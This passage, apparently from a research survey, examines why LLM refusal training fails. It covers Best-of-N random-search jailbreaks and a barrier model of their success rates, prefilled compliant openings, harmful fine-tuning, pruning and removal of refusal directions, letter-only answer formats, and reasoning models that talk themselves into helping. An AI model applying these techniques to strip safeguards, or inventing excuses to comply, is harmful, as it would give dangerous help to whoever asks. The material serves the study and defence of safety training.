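Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes both the fixed power law and the explanation of the exponential term. Instead of starting from a distribution of p, Biroli starts from a guess about what happens on each try. In physics, the chance that a jiggling particle crosses a barrier falls exponentially with the barrier's height. Biroli treats a harmful answer in the same way, as a crossing from a safe region to an unsafe one:

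p = e^(−F − R/T)

F is a barrier that stays fixed for a given request, however the attacker rewrites it. R is a random barrier that takes a new value for each variation of the request. T is the temperature at which the model samples its answer. If the formula gives more than 1, p is 1.

The random barriers R for one request follow an exponential distribution, in which low values are common and high ones increasingly rare. Each request has its own average R. Biroli assumes that, across requests, F and the logarithm of the average R each follow a bell curve. Five numbers then describe a model under a given kind of attack: the mean and spread of F, the mean and spread of that logarithm, and the correlation between the two.

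In Qwen2.5 3B, a small open chat model, F is 1.81 for a typical request and the average R is about 2.5. At a temperature of 1, a variation with no random barrier would succeed e^(−1.81), or 16%, of the time, and one with an average random barrier would succeed 1.4% of the time. The mean success rate over all variations is 4.7%, because a minority with unusually low barriers account for most of the successes. This also suggests why new variations usually do better than repeats of the same one, because further tries with a high-barrier variation will mostly fail as well.

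Biroli fitted the five numbers to experiments with harmful requests from AdvBench, a public test set. Two Qwen chat models received 400 requests, each in 100 variations with 300 answers per variation. Three other models received 100 requests each and fewer tries. Most variations added random noise to the vectors that represent the request's words, which requires access to the model's internals. A smaller experiment used letter changes like those of Hughes and colleagues, and the same formula fitted the results with different values for the five numbers.

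In the table below, the combined barrier is −log of a request's average p over all variations, so a combined barrier of 4.40 means an average p of about 1.2%.

| Model | Typical fixed barrier F | Typical random barrier R | Mean combined barrier | Spread of combined barrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, base | 0.56 | 0.13 | 0.72 | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, chat | 2.14 | 8.1 | 4.40 | 1.76 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, chat | 1.81 | 2.5 | 3.07 | 0.55 |
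| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 0.47 | 7.2 | 2.75 | 1.89 |
| Gemma 2 9B, chat | 2.68 | 0.40 | 3.03 | 0.69 |

A comparison of the base and post-trained versions of Qwen2.5 7B, which share an architecture and received noise of the same strength, shows that the barriers come from training. The base model has almost no barrier, and about half of its answers counted as harmful. Post-training raised both parts of the barrier, especially the random one, and lowered the typical p to about 1%.

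The two chat models have similar combined barriers, but nearly all of Gemma's is fixed, so one variation works about as well as another. Llama's is almost entirely random, so a lucky variation removes most of the protection. Biroli notes that the developers trained the models with different methods, DPO for Llama and reinforcement learning for Gemma, but does not test whether this caused the difference.

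Biroli adjusted the strength of the noise separately for each model to bring its typical success rate to about 1% to 5%, so the table does not rank the models by safety. The fixed barrier, F, also depends on the strength of the attack. As the noise on Qwen2.5 3B increased from its weakest to its strongest setting, the average F fell from 5.0 to 1.4. F stays the same from one variation to the next only if the attack's strength does too, so it describes a model and an attack together, not a fixed property of the request.

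### Extrapolating to 10,000 tries

With five parameters, the model reproduced the success rates on Qwen2.5 3B, for up to 100 variations and 100 answers each, almost as accurately as fitting every request separately, which took 800 parameters. Its main success is in forecasting. Biroli used results from up to 100 variations to predict the outcome of separate runs with 10,000. Beyond the first 100, the predicted share of unbroken requests was typically off by a factor of 1.2 on both Qwen chat models. The method of Feng and colleagues was off by factors of 1.6 and 1.9. A plain power law was off by a factor of 1.4 to 20, depending on the model and the judge.

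This is consistent with the good results that Feng and colleagues report, since they measured errors in percentage points of ASR. If 2% of requests are unbroken and a method predicts 3.8%, its estimate of the unbroken share is 1.9 times too high, but its forecast of ASR is off by less than two points. The Beta method is good enough for estimating how many requests will be broken, but Biroli's is better for estimating how many will remain unbroken.

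The two methods give different predictions for large numbers of tries because they assume different numbers of extremely hard requests. A bell curve of barriers contains fewer of them than a Beta distribution does, so the share of unbroken requests falls faster than a power law predicts. On Qwen2.5 7B, the exponent rose steadily from 0.33 at 30 tries to 0.89 at 3,000. With an exponent of 0.33, ten times as many tries would leave 47% of the remaining requests unbroken, and with 0.89 only 13%. A stricter judge gave lower exponents, but they rose in the same way. A rising exponent would also explain why the forecasts of Hughes and colleagues were too low for the models that were easiest to break.

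Biroli attributes the exponential term of Halder and colleagues to the length of the test set. Any finite list contains a hardest request. Once the search has broken nearly all the others, the curve follows that one request, and the survival of a single request always falls exponentially. Biroli checked this by drawing random subsets of the 400 requests. The exponential decline began later in larger subsets, as one would expect if the length of the list were responsible.

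The two explanations differ less than they seem to. A strong attack raises the p of even the hardest request on a list, so the exponential decline starts earlier and is more likely to show up within the number of tries an experiment allows. The remaining dispute is whether the minimum would persist in an endless list of requests. Biroli used only random noise, so settling this would require repeating Biroli's test with the attack strings of Halder and colleagues.

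The formula works well for moderate changes in temperature. Using data from temperature 1, it predicted success rates at four other temperatures between 0.5 and 1.5, with errors 4 to 7 times smaller than those of a version in which temperature affected the whole barrier. But as T approaches 0, R/T grows without limit, so the formula predicts that every variation will fail, whereas Best-of-N still works at temperature 0. The answer at that temperature depends almost entirely on the prompt, so the analogy of a particle crossing the barrier by chance no longer applies.

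### What the judges counted

These probabilities depend on which classifier judges whether an answer is harmful. Biroli's main judge, Granite Guardian, flagged 4.4% of Qwen2.5 3B's answers, while a stricter classifier from HarmBench flagged 0.3% of the same answers. A blind check of 500 answers by hand confirmed only 14% of Granite's flags, compared with 79% of the HarmBench classifier's and 88% of those on which both agreed.

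Granite's errors were worst on the 20 hardest requests, where they mattered most. Only 2 of the 97 answers that Granite alone had flagged there were harmful. It wrongly flagged about 1.4% of all answers to these requests, so p could not appear to fall below that rate. As a result, the exponential decline for this model began after only about 100 tries. With the HarmBench classifier, the decline did not appear within 10,000 tries, and the barrier model predicts it at around 20,000. Halder and colleagues also used an automated judge, so false alarms may have contributed to their exponential term, particularly if attack strings produced garbled answers that were easy to misread.

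Biroli's forecasts stayed accurate with the stricter labels, so the general form of the model doesn't depend on Granite's mistakes, but the sizes of the barriers do. The mean combined barrier of Qwen2.5 3B was 3.07 by Granite's labels and 7.56 when both judges had to agree. These correspond to a p of 5% and 0.05%, respectively.

The judges may also have missed many harmful answers. Of 96 answers that both had passed as safe, 3 were harmful. The sample is tiny, but about 3.8 million answers fell into this group. If only 1% of them were harmful, that would be 38,000, more than the roughly 29,000 harmful answers that the manual check suggests at least one judge caught. Some of the requests that seemed to survive may therefore have produced harmful answers.

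The experiments were also limited to open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters and requests in English, and the software cut answers off after 96 tokens. Nobody has shown that the same five numbers would apply to a leading commercial model, where classifiers and account bans add other kinds of barriers.

### Reading the barrier from the residual stream

Biroli looked for a barrier in the residual stream because a good forecast does not show that anything inside the model corresponds to one. Biroli assumed that a single flat boundary separates safe from unsafe text, an idea taken from work on the single refusal direction.

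At layer 30 of 36 in Qwen2.5 3B, Biroli subtracted the average vector for safe answers from the average vector for unsafe answers to the same variation. Averaging these differences over many requests gave a direction that separated the two kinds of answer well. This is not very surprising, since a harmful answer and a refusal contain very different words.

Biroli trained a linear probe to predict, before the model had written anything, whether one variation of a request would succeed more or less often than others of the same request. The probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector at the altered request's last token. On requests left out of its training, it explained 69% of the differences in log p. At their best layers, similar probes explained 76% for Llama and 70% for Qwen2.5 7B, but only 19% for Gemma. Gemma's low figure is partly due to noisy measurements, but it also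 fits the barrier model, since Gemma has hardly any random barrier for a probe to detect.

In every model, the probe had no predictive power at the input layer and performed best 80% to 95% of the way through the network. The network seems to determine its response to a particular variation as it processes the prompt. Much of the outcome is settled by the last few layers, although sampling still determines any single answer.

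Biroli then used 30 requests to test whether these directions affect the outcome. Adding the probe's direction to the prompt's vectors, at about half their usual length, raised the rate of harmful answers from 6.1% to 15.6%, and subtracting it lowered the rate to 2.5%. A random direction of the same size had no consistent effect. However, a change as small as the natural differences between variations had only about a thirtieth of the effect that the probe's predictions would imply.

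In a second experiment, Biroli slightly adjusted the noise in the prompt instead, moving the probe's reading by about as much as it normally differs between variations. The rate of harmful answers rose from 5.6% to 16.4% when the adjustment lowered the predicted barrier, and fell to 2.2% when it raised the barrier. This time the effect was close to the predicted size. Random adjustments barely changed the rate.

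The two experiments suggest that the probe measures something closely tied to success, but that its direction is only a small part of the mechanism. A variation that lowers the barrier must also change the vectors in ways that shifting them along the probe's direction does not reproduce. The evidence comes from one small model and mostly from Granite's labels, though the main results pointed the same way with the stricter classifier.

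### Advice to defenders

In the barrier model, the requests still unbroken after N tries are roughly those with a combined barrier above log N, which is 9.2 for 10,000 tries. Adding 1 to every barrier means an attacker needs 2.7 times as many tries for the same result. To make the attacker need 1,000 times as many, a developer would have to add 6.9 to every barrier.

Biroli also concludes that a wide spread of barriers can be a better defence than the same high barrier for every request, because a few requests then last much longer, although some are easier to break early. With enough tries, a random search will eventually get over any barrier of moderate height, and when all the barriers are alike, it gets over them at about the same time. Suppose the barriers average 4, which corresponds to a p of 1.8%. With a spread of 0.5, the search breaks about 18% of requests within 10 tries and 99.98%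 within 1,000. With a spread of 2, it breaks about 31% within 10 tries, but only 93% within 1,000.

Whether that is a good trade depends on which requests get the strongest protection. ASR counts all requests equally, but a developer would gladly accept weak protection for crude jokes in return for very strong protection against requests for help with biological weapons. A wide spread that left the most dangerous requests with the weakest protection would be worse than a narrow one. Biroli's advice is therefore more useful if the highest barriers are built where a single success would do the most harm.

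### Why the probability is not zero

The view explains well how risk grows with effort. It shows why single-try tests are misleading and why attacks change places in the rankings, and it supports forecasts a hundred times beyond the data. But it doesn't explain the values of p, and so doesn't explain why the model ever answers.

Softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so a model that samples its words can in principle write anything. But this does not explain why p is so often around one in a hundred or one in a thousand. If a harmful answer needed ten tokens in a row that each had a chance of one in 1,000, its probability would be 10^(−30), too low for any search to find it.

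Nguyen and colleagues gave Llama 2 each request 100 times without altering it. At each step, their software allowed only the 40 most likely tokens, then narrowed those to the ones that made up the top 90% of the probability. This ruled out the very unlikely tokens that softmax permits, but Llama 2 still gave harmful answers to roughly half of the requests. Those answers must therefore have been among the model's fairly ordinary options. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that training produces "probabilistic suppression rather than robust exclusion" of harmful behaviour. They also mention another explanation, that more samples simply produce more incoherent answers that fool a judge, but they regard their informal reading of the answers as a hint in favour of suppression.

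Hughes and colleagues suggest that Best-of-N may break any request given enough tries, which would require every request to have a p above zero. The statistical models cannot confirm this because they assume it. A Beta distribution puts no requests at exactly zero, and every barrier in Biroli's model has a finite height. When both judges had to agree, 43 of the 400 requests to Qwen2.5 7B survived all 10,000 variations. A request with a p of one in 100,000 would survive that many tries 90% of the time, so we can't tell from these results whether the 43 requests are impossible to break or just very unlikely to break.

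Chance also cannot fully explain why Best-of-N works, since altering a request works much better than repeating it over hundreds of tries. The alterations change p itself, and Biroli's probe can detect much of this change before the model generates any text. Describing the change as a lower barrier names and quantifies it, but does not identify what refusal training failed to cover.

Two models could have the same distribution of p for different reasons. One might recognise every harmful request but sometimes begin with a compliant opening and continue from there. The other might reliably refuse the harmful requests it recognised but fail to recognise some of the scrambled ones. Their ASR@N curves would be identical, but the first model would need training on recovering after a bad start, and the second would need training on a wider range of inputs.

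## The view that refusal training is shallow

Shallow alignment means that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer, so a model that happens to start without refusing continues much as it would have without the training. This would explain why a harmful answer hundreds of tokens long can still have around a one in a hundred chance of appearing on a single try.

In this view, the per-attempt probability is roughly the product of two chances:

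p = (chance of a compliant opening) × (chance that the answer then turns out harmful)

Suppose 2% of the model's answers open by complying. If half of those turn out harmful, p is 1% and a search needs about 100 tries on average. If the model usually switched to refusing after such an opening, and only 5% turned out harmful, p would be 0.1% and the search would need about 1,000 tries.

### Stock openings

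Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) made this diagnosis in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* after studying Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B. They sent the chat versions 330 harmful requests. Llama 2 7B Chat began its answer with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and Gemma began with "I am unable" in 96.7%.

To test whether these phrases affect if an answer is harmful or are only a habit of style, the team wrote the first words of each answer for the base models and let the models finish it. GPT-4 then judged whether the finished answers were harmful.

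| Base model | Harmful answers with no opening supplied | With "I apologize" | With "I apologize, but I cannot" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 68.6% | 14.4% | 2.1% |
| Gemma 7B | 85.4% | 14.1% | 1.0% |

The models had already learned in pretraining that people who begin by refusing rarely go on to help. A developer can therefore make a model mostly safe just by making it more likely to begin with a refusal.

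To see whether real safety training works like this, Qi and colleagues compared chat models with their base models one token at a time. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. If P(v) is the chat model's probability for token v and Q(v) the base model's, the divergence is

D = the sum over all tokens v of P(v) × log(P(v)/Q(v))

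and it is zero when the two models agree. The researchers gave both models a harmful request along with the first part of a harmful answer, and computed D for the next token. It was much larger over the first few tokens than later on. Once a harmful answer was under way, the chat model's predictions were close to those of a model that had never learned to refuse.

Llama 2 7B Chat fits this view. When Qi and colleagues wrote the first 5 tokens of a harmful answer, the model completed it harmfully 42.1% of the time. The rate rose to 51.5% with 10 tokens and 57.0% with 40. It levelled off well short of 100%, so the training had some effect beyond the opening. Nurlanov and colleagues saw this effect too in their random local search, where some strings produced a compliant opening followed by a refusal.

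Qi and colleagues also connect shallow alignment to crude search. When they varied the sampling settings but not the requests, the model gave harmful answers to 54.9% of the requests. They suggest that random sampling sometimes produces a response without the usual refusal opening, and that little then stops the model from complying. In support of this, the rate fell to 11.3% after they trained the model to recover from harmful openings.

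Llama 2 dates from 2023, but newer models show a similar pattern. Zhou and Wang found that a different first token can be enough to get a harmful answer from Gemma 4 and, less often, from Qwen 3.8.

### Why training rewards the shortcut

Neither of the usual training methods penalises a model for learning only the opening of a refusal. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates refusals written by people, who don't naturally give half a recipe and then decline. In reinforcement learning, the model is graded on its own answers. Once it nearly always opens with a refusal, it gets almost no practice in stopping partway through a harmful answer.

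Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add a second reason, which is that the later words of a refusal are easy to predict. In supervised fine-tuning, the loss pushes up the logit of each desired token with a strength of 1 − p, where p is the model's probability for that token. A refusal's first word, which has a probability of 1% in the base model, gets a push of 0.99, while a later word that the model already predicts with 99% confidence gets 0.01.

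Lyu and colleagues prove that the training signal nearly vanishes at later positions if the base model is almost certain of every later token. But when they measured two Llama base models, the average probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions and then settled at around 0.5. That average may combine many near-certain tokens with a few uncertain ones, but it is still far from the near-certainty about every later token that the theorem assumes. The measurements support the claim that the signal is weaker for later tokens, but not that it nearly vanishes.

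*Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* (Young, 2026) covers reinforcement learning where the objective is to keep expected harm low while staying close to the base model. Young proves that a token position contributes to the training signal only to the extent that the choice of token there changes the expected harm of the whole answer.

For example, suppose a half-trained model opens half its answers with a refusal and half with compliance. Every refusal is harmless, and every compliant opening leads to harm. If harm is scored as 0 or 1, expected harm is 0.5 before the first token and either 0 or 1 after it. The first token therefore accounts for all the variance in harm, 0.25, and later tokens get no training signal. If one in five of the compliant openings instead turns into a refusal at the tenth token, the total variance is 0.24. The first token accounts for 0.16 of this and the tenth for 0.08,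 so training can reinforce the switch to refusal.

Young concludes that shallow alignment is the best solution to the standard objective, and that better optimization wouldn't remove it. But the example shows that training can deepen refusal if the model sometimes returns to refusing on its own. Young's prediction of how far each position will move from the base model also assumes that each position has separate parameters. A real transformer uses the same weights at every position, so training on the opening may also change later predictions. This could be why Llama 2 did not complete every harmful answer that Qi and colleagues had started for it.

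Preference data may add to the problem. Qi, Qiu and colleagues report in *Shallow Preference Signals* that the signal distinguishing preferred from rejected answers often lies mostly in the early tokens. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) argues more broadly that safety training makes existing refusal patterns more likely but does not remove the ability to produce harmful content.

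A model can decide whether to refuse partway through its output instead of at the start. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model that learns to write an assessment of a request, then a decision, and only then a reply. Its divergence from a version without the safety training was spread over the assessment, peaked around the decision and faded afterwards. Young's analysis predicts this pattern, since the decision is the point that determines whether the reply will be harmful. Overwriting the decision made replies safer or more harmful, depending on the direction of the change.

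However, moving the decision or lengthening the refusal may not be enough. Lyu and colleagues inserted a short harmful passage at a random point in a refusal and let the model continue. The answer could turn harmful even after a long refusal. They conclude that the underlying weakness is the model's tendency to continue whatever has just begun, at any point in the response. This attack requires control over the model's output, so someone who can only send prompts cannot use it.

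### Six steps of fine-tuning

A few fine-tuning updates can remove most of a model's refusals, though someone who can only send prompts cannot fine-tune the model. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. Its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% before fine-tuning to 22.4% after two updates to the weights, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The training signal and the change in the model's predictions were both largest at the first few tokens of the answer.

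That could be a coincidence, so the team repeated the training with a penalty for changing the model's predictions, which was much stronger for the first five tokens of an answer than for the rest. Ordinary training on the harmful examples raised the rate of harmful answers to 88.9% for Llama 2 and 81.6% for Gemma. With the penalty, the rates were 4.6% and 1.9%. The penalty also helped when Llama 2 was trained on a harmless task, summarising conversations. Its rate of harmful answers after that training was 23.4% without the penalty and 3.2% with it, and the summaries were almost as good. So fine-tuning seems to remove refusal in these two models largely by changing how answers begin.

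### How few weights carry refusal

Huang, Chen and Dong note in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) that existing work explains this fragility in one of two ways. Some researchers, including Qi and colleagues, look at changes in a model's output, while others look at the geometry of training in weight space. The second approach starts from evidence that refusal depends on a small part of the network.

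Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, looked for this part in the Llama 2 chat models. They multiplied each weight by the gradient of the loss with respect to it, which estimates how much the loss would change if the weight were zero. They did this once for refusals and once for ordinary helpful answers, then picked out the weights that mattered a lot only for refusals.

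Setting fewer than 3% of the weights in Llama 2 7B Chat to zero raised its attack success rate (ASR) from 0 to over 90%. Average accuracy on six general tests stayed above 50%, compared with 58% originally. Breaking each weight matrix into 4,096 components and removing fewer than 100 of them (about 2.5%) had the same effect.

Refusal depends on more than this 3% of the weights, because refusing a request also requires understanding it. The 3% is only the part that the model can lose without losing much else. When the team removed the weights most important for refusal, whether or not they also mattered for other tasks, accuracy dropped to about 35%.

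Freezing the weights that matter for refusal did little to preserve it when Wei and colleagues fine-tuned the model on harmless instructions and answers. With 100 training examples, the attack success rate was 94% with no weights frozen and 89% with two-thirds of all weights frozen. The researchers suspect that fine-tuning creates new routes around the original mechanism. Their measure counts any answer without a refusal phrase as a success, so it probably overstates the harm.

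### Random noise and chosen directions

Peng and colleagues found a safety basin within which refusal survives random changes to the weights, which seems to contradict all this. *AsFT* (2025) defines the basin as the set of changes along two random directions, up to a maximum size, that keep the attack success rate below a chosen threshold. That definition doesn't cover fine-tuning, which follows a direction set by its data.

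Peng and colleagues tracked how fine-tuning moves a model's weights. Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples raised the ASR on 80 requests to 90% for Llama 2 and 95% for Vicuna. When they trained Llama 2 on 100 harmful examples, each pass through the data moved the weights further from their starting point, until they left the basin. When the team mixed in 100 examples of safe answers, the weights stayed inside the basin, and the ASR stayed at 0.2% for Llama 2 and 1.3% for Vicuna.

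Models can withstand random noise and still be fragile because they have so many weights. Suppose refusal is sensitive to changes along d directions in a space of n weights. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, show that a random step has only about d/n of its squared length along those directions. With 1,000 sensitive directions and 7 billion weights, that is about one part in 7 million. (Sensitive directions are different from the weights that Wei and colleagues removed. Random noise changes those weights as much as any others, but by small, uncoordinated amounts, while pruning sets them all to zero.)

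Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, compared random directions with the worst one. For Qwen2.5 7B, they established with 99% confidence that more than 90% of random directions leave safety unchanged at a certain noise level. They used optimization to find the most damaging direction, and even a small step along it ruined the model. Ten steps of fine-tuning on harmful examples affected safety much as that worst direction did, but the model's mathematics, coding and general knowledge survived.

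They also prove that a wide basin gives some protection against any change to the weights, even a deliberately chosen one, but only if the change is very small. Suppose a model's safety score averages 0.9 out of 1 when noise with standard deviation σ is added to every weight. After any fine-tuning that moves the weights by less than 1.28σ in total, the average score under the same noise stays above 0.5. For Qwen2.5 7B, σ is 0.003, so the guarantee covers a total movement of up to about 0.004. Random noise of the same strength moves the model's 7 billion weights by a total of about 0.003 × √(7 billion), or 250. The model therefore tolerates random changes about 65,000 times larger than the largest change the guarantee covers.

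It is harder to explain why harmless training weakens refusal, since a set of maths problems has nothing to do with refusal. Springer and colleagues argue that such training starts out almost at right angles to the sensitive directions and then curves towards them, because each update changes the gradient that determines the next. Under their assumptions, the distance moved along the sensitive directions grows at least as fast as the square of training time. The damage grows with the square of that distance, and so at least as fast as the fourth power of training time. At that rate, training for twice as long does 16 times the damage. The result applies only to early training and to tasks that meet their curvature condition, but it would explain why refusal can appear stable at first and then fail suddenly.

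None of this geometry protects a model against Best-of-N. Chen and colleagues extend their guarantee to small changes in the vectors that represent a prompt's words, but they say it does not cover random capitalization, which splits words into different tokens and moves the vectors too far.

### Models that reason their way past refusal

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, so their first words are usually neither a refusal nor a compliant opening. Training a model to reason about mathematics or code can still undo its refusals. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) tested open models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on 313 plainly worded harmful requests. The models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of the requests before reasoning training and to between 60% and 95% afterwards. The judge rated answers from 1 (completely safe) to 5, and the threshold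 for harmful was 2, so these figures include fairly mild failures.

In 20% to 60% of the harmful answers, depending on the model, the model had invented a reason to help. It might assume that someone asking how to steal credit card data was a security professional testing a shop's defences, though nothing in the request suggested this. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking. The models could still recognise harmful requests. When asked directly, they labelled 95% to 99% of the requests unsafe.

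Yong and Bach studied the activations of one of the models, s1.1 7B, a Qwen chat model further trained on 1,000 science and puzzle problems. They found a direction in the residual stream for willingness to comply and another for how harmful a request seems. Even at the last token of the prompt, before any reasoning, s1.1 scored much higher on compliance than the original Qwen model. Across 102 cases, a self-jailbreaking sentence in the reasoning raised the compliance score further, by 3.1 on average, and lowered the harmfulness score by an average of 2.9. When they had the model rewrite the sentence without the excuse, neither score changed much.

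Pushing the model's internal state back towards "harmful" after such a sentence restored many refusals, which suggests that the drop in perceived harm helps cause the harmful answer. Adding 50 examples of reasoning about safety to the training data raised the refusal rate above 95%. But the reasoning in about 37% of the safe answers still contained an excuse, so the model had mostly learned to refuse despite its own arguments.

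Shallow alignment only partly explains this failure. The models kept their knowledge of harm while refusal failed, as one would expect if safety training had added only a thin layer on top of that knowledge. But the failure developed over many sentences of reasoning, as the models' assessment of the request changed, so a different first word would not be enough to explain it.

### When the answer must be a letter

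An instruction about answer format can also suppress refusal. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on 3,668 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security. They asked each question in two forms, one with four options and an instruction to reply with only a letter, and one without options. Without options, Llama refused in about 10% of attempts and Qwen in about 1%. With the letter format, both models almost never refused, even on questions they usually refused without options.

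The instruction to give only a letter caused the drop in refusals. On questions that Llama usually refused in open-ended form, the probability that its response began with a refusal was about 0.5 when the prompt listed the options without that instruction, and 0.05 when the instruction was added. Telling the model that the question was multiple-choice had much less effect.

Internal evidence suggests that the letter form changes how the model handles a question before it writes anything. At one layer of Llama, Epifantsev and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the model's state and the refusal direction, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For questions that the model usually refused, it was 0.11 to 0.12 in the open form and less than 0.04 in the letter form. Harmless prompts scored about 0.03. A simpler reading is that the letter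 takes the place where a refusal would have started. If safety depends on the opening, a rule about the opening can switch it off without any argument, disguise or strange text, but this would not explain a change that begins earlier.

The team also disabled the ten attention heads (units that carry information between token positions) that contributed most to the answer letters. This raised the probability of a refusal opening in the letter format from under 1% to about 5%, while disabling random heads had almost no effect. The letter heads therefore compete with refusal in Llama, but they account for only a small part of the suppression. The experiment did not bring refusal back in Qwen. Choosing a letter is much less harmful than writing out instructions, so the result is better evidence of how easily refusal switches off than of what an attacker could gain.

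### Whether the opening is the whole story

Critics of the shallow view can reply that some attacks change how the model interprets the request, and that the compliant opening is only a result of this change. Role-play and invented professional reasons may work this way. If a model interprets a request as harmless, training it to stop partway through a harmful answer may not help, because it would not identify the answer as harmful. Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026) argue in *Alignment-Weighted DPO* that models are vulnerable to disguised requests because their safety training lacks deep reasoning. This is also a claim that the training is shallow, but it concerns how well the model interprets a request rather than how many tokens the training affects.

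The two explanations call for different tests. One is to ask a model whether a disguised request is harmful. Another is to supply a refusal opening and check whether the rest of the answer stays safe. If the model labels the request harmful but answers it anyway, it has recognised the harm and failed to refuse. If it labels the request harmless, the disguise has kept it from recognising the harm. Yong and Bach's models showed signs of both problems. They recognised harmful requests when asked, but came to treat them as less harmful while reasoning.

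Scrambled requests are harder for the shallow view to explain. Random capitals add no excuse or fictional setting, yet they work even at temperature 0, where chance plays almost no part in choosing the opening. Biroli's probe could also predict much of a variation's success before the model wrote anything. The shallow view explains why changing the opening is often enough to get a harmful answer, but not why random capitals would change the opening. They might make the request harder to recognise as harmful, or they might disrupt whatever turns that recognition into a refusal. Since nearly all of a model's refusals start with the same few words, that second step could be simple enough to depend on only a few internal directions.

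## The view that few internal directions control refusal

If one direction in the residual stream determines whether a model refuses, anything that weakens the component along that direction can produce a harmful answer. Random search would then need few tries. For example, if a random change to a prompt has a 10% chance of weakening any one refusal signal enough to disable it, a model with only one signal would take about ten tries to break. A model with three independent signals, any of which can trigger a refusal, would take about 1,000 because all three have to fail at once.

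Most of the evidence for this view comes from experiments in which researchers directly changed a model's internal vectors, so it is stronger evidence about how models implement refusal than about what a prompt can do.

### The difference in means

Arditi and colleagues took their refusal direction from the difference in means

r = (average of x over harmful instructions) − (average of x over harmless instructions)

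where x is the residual-stream vector. They used 128 instructions of each kind and computed r at every layer, for each of the few tokens that the chat format inserts between the user's instruction and the model's answer. A model with 32 layers and five such tokens yields 160 candidates. The team tried each candidate on 32 more instructions of each kind. They kept the one that best stopped refusals when they removed it and best caused refusals when they added it, while changing other behaviour as little as possible.

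The team added r at every token, but only in the layer it came from. They removed it at every token and in every layer, so that no later layer could write it back. Suppose the component along r averages 10 for harmful instructions and 2 for harmless ones. Adding r raises the component for a typical harmless instruction from 2 to 10, the average for harmful ones. Removing r sets the component to 0 for both kinds of instruction.

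The 13 models came from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families and had between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. Without intervention, they refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions, and removing one direction made them refuse far fewer. When the team added the direction to Gemma 7B and asked for three health benefits of yoga, the model refused on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

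Arditi and colleagues also deleted the direction permanently by editing the model's weights, which cost less than $5 of computing for a model with 70 billion parameters. The edited Qwen models gave harmful answers to between 78% and 84% of HarmBench requests. On the two smaller Qwen models, this matched a gradient-guided search for a separate string for each request. But even in these original experiments, removing one direction did not always remove most refusals. Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 79.9% of requests without its system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation), but to only 22.6% with it. For Llama 2 70B, the figures were 62.9% and 4.4%.

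The edit did little damage to other abilities. In the largest model of each family, scores on tests of general knowledge, science and mathematics changed by at most 1.5 percentage points. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points in all five models. This drop may partly reflect the missing refusals, because TruthfulQA covers conspiracy theories, stereotypes and misinformation, which a model might otherwise decline to discuss.

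This effect depends on which directions are removed. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) reports that removing up to ten random directions left the refusal rates of Qwen 3 8B and 14B unchanged but made the much smaller Qwen 3 1.7B more compliant. Newer models vary in how easily they lose refusal. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Richard Young, 2026) compared five pairs of older and newer open models after removing refusal directions. Across the pairs, the newer model's refusal rate ranged from 1 percentage point below the older model's to 37 points above it.

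Arditi and colleagues describe their result as an existence proof. They chose the direction by rules of thumb, and they say its meaning is unclear, since it might represent harm or danger rather than refusal itself.

### Cones of directions

A difference in means gives one direction per layer and token, so it can't show whether other directions would also work. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used gradient descent to adjust a random vector towards three goals: removing it should make the model answer harmful requests, adding it should make the model refuse harmless ones, and removing it should barely change answers to harmless requests. Removing the resulting directions stopped refusals about as well as removing the difference in means, and the drop in TruthfulQA scores was about 40% smaller.

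They then searched for several directions b₁, …, b_N at right angles to each other, such that every combination

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with no λ below zero

also controls refusal. These combinations form a cone. In two dimensions it is the quarter of the plane between two perpendicular arrows. The λs can't be negative because a negative one would push against refusal. The team found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. As they added dimensions, more of the directions inside the cone worked badly. Larger Qwen models supported more dimensions, possibly because their vectors are longer (5,120 numbers in the 14B model, 1,536 in the 1.5B model).

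A five-dimensional cone could arise from a single mechanism. Suppose only one direction, c, controls refusal, and it runs through the middle of the cone, equally close to all five edges. Each edge then has a cosine similarity of 1/√5, or 0.45, with c. Adding any edge pushes the model towards refusal, and removing one deletes a fifth of the component along c, which may be enough to prevent refusal on some requests. All five edges would therefore appear to be refusal directions, even though only c controls refusal. This would also explain why more directions fail as the cone gains dimensions.

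Wollschläger and colleagues also found that perpendicular directions can still depend on each other. In Gemma 2 2B, they found a direction perpendicular to the difference in means. Removing either direction weakened the other in later layers, because those layers don't process perpendicular components separately. The researchers therefore propose a stricter test, representational independence. Two directions pass if removing either one leaves the cosine similarity between the other and the model's vectors unchanged at every layer.

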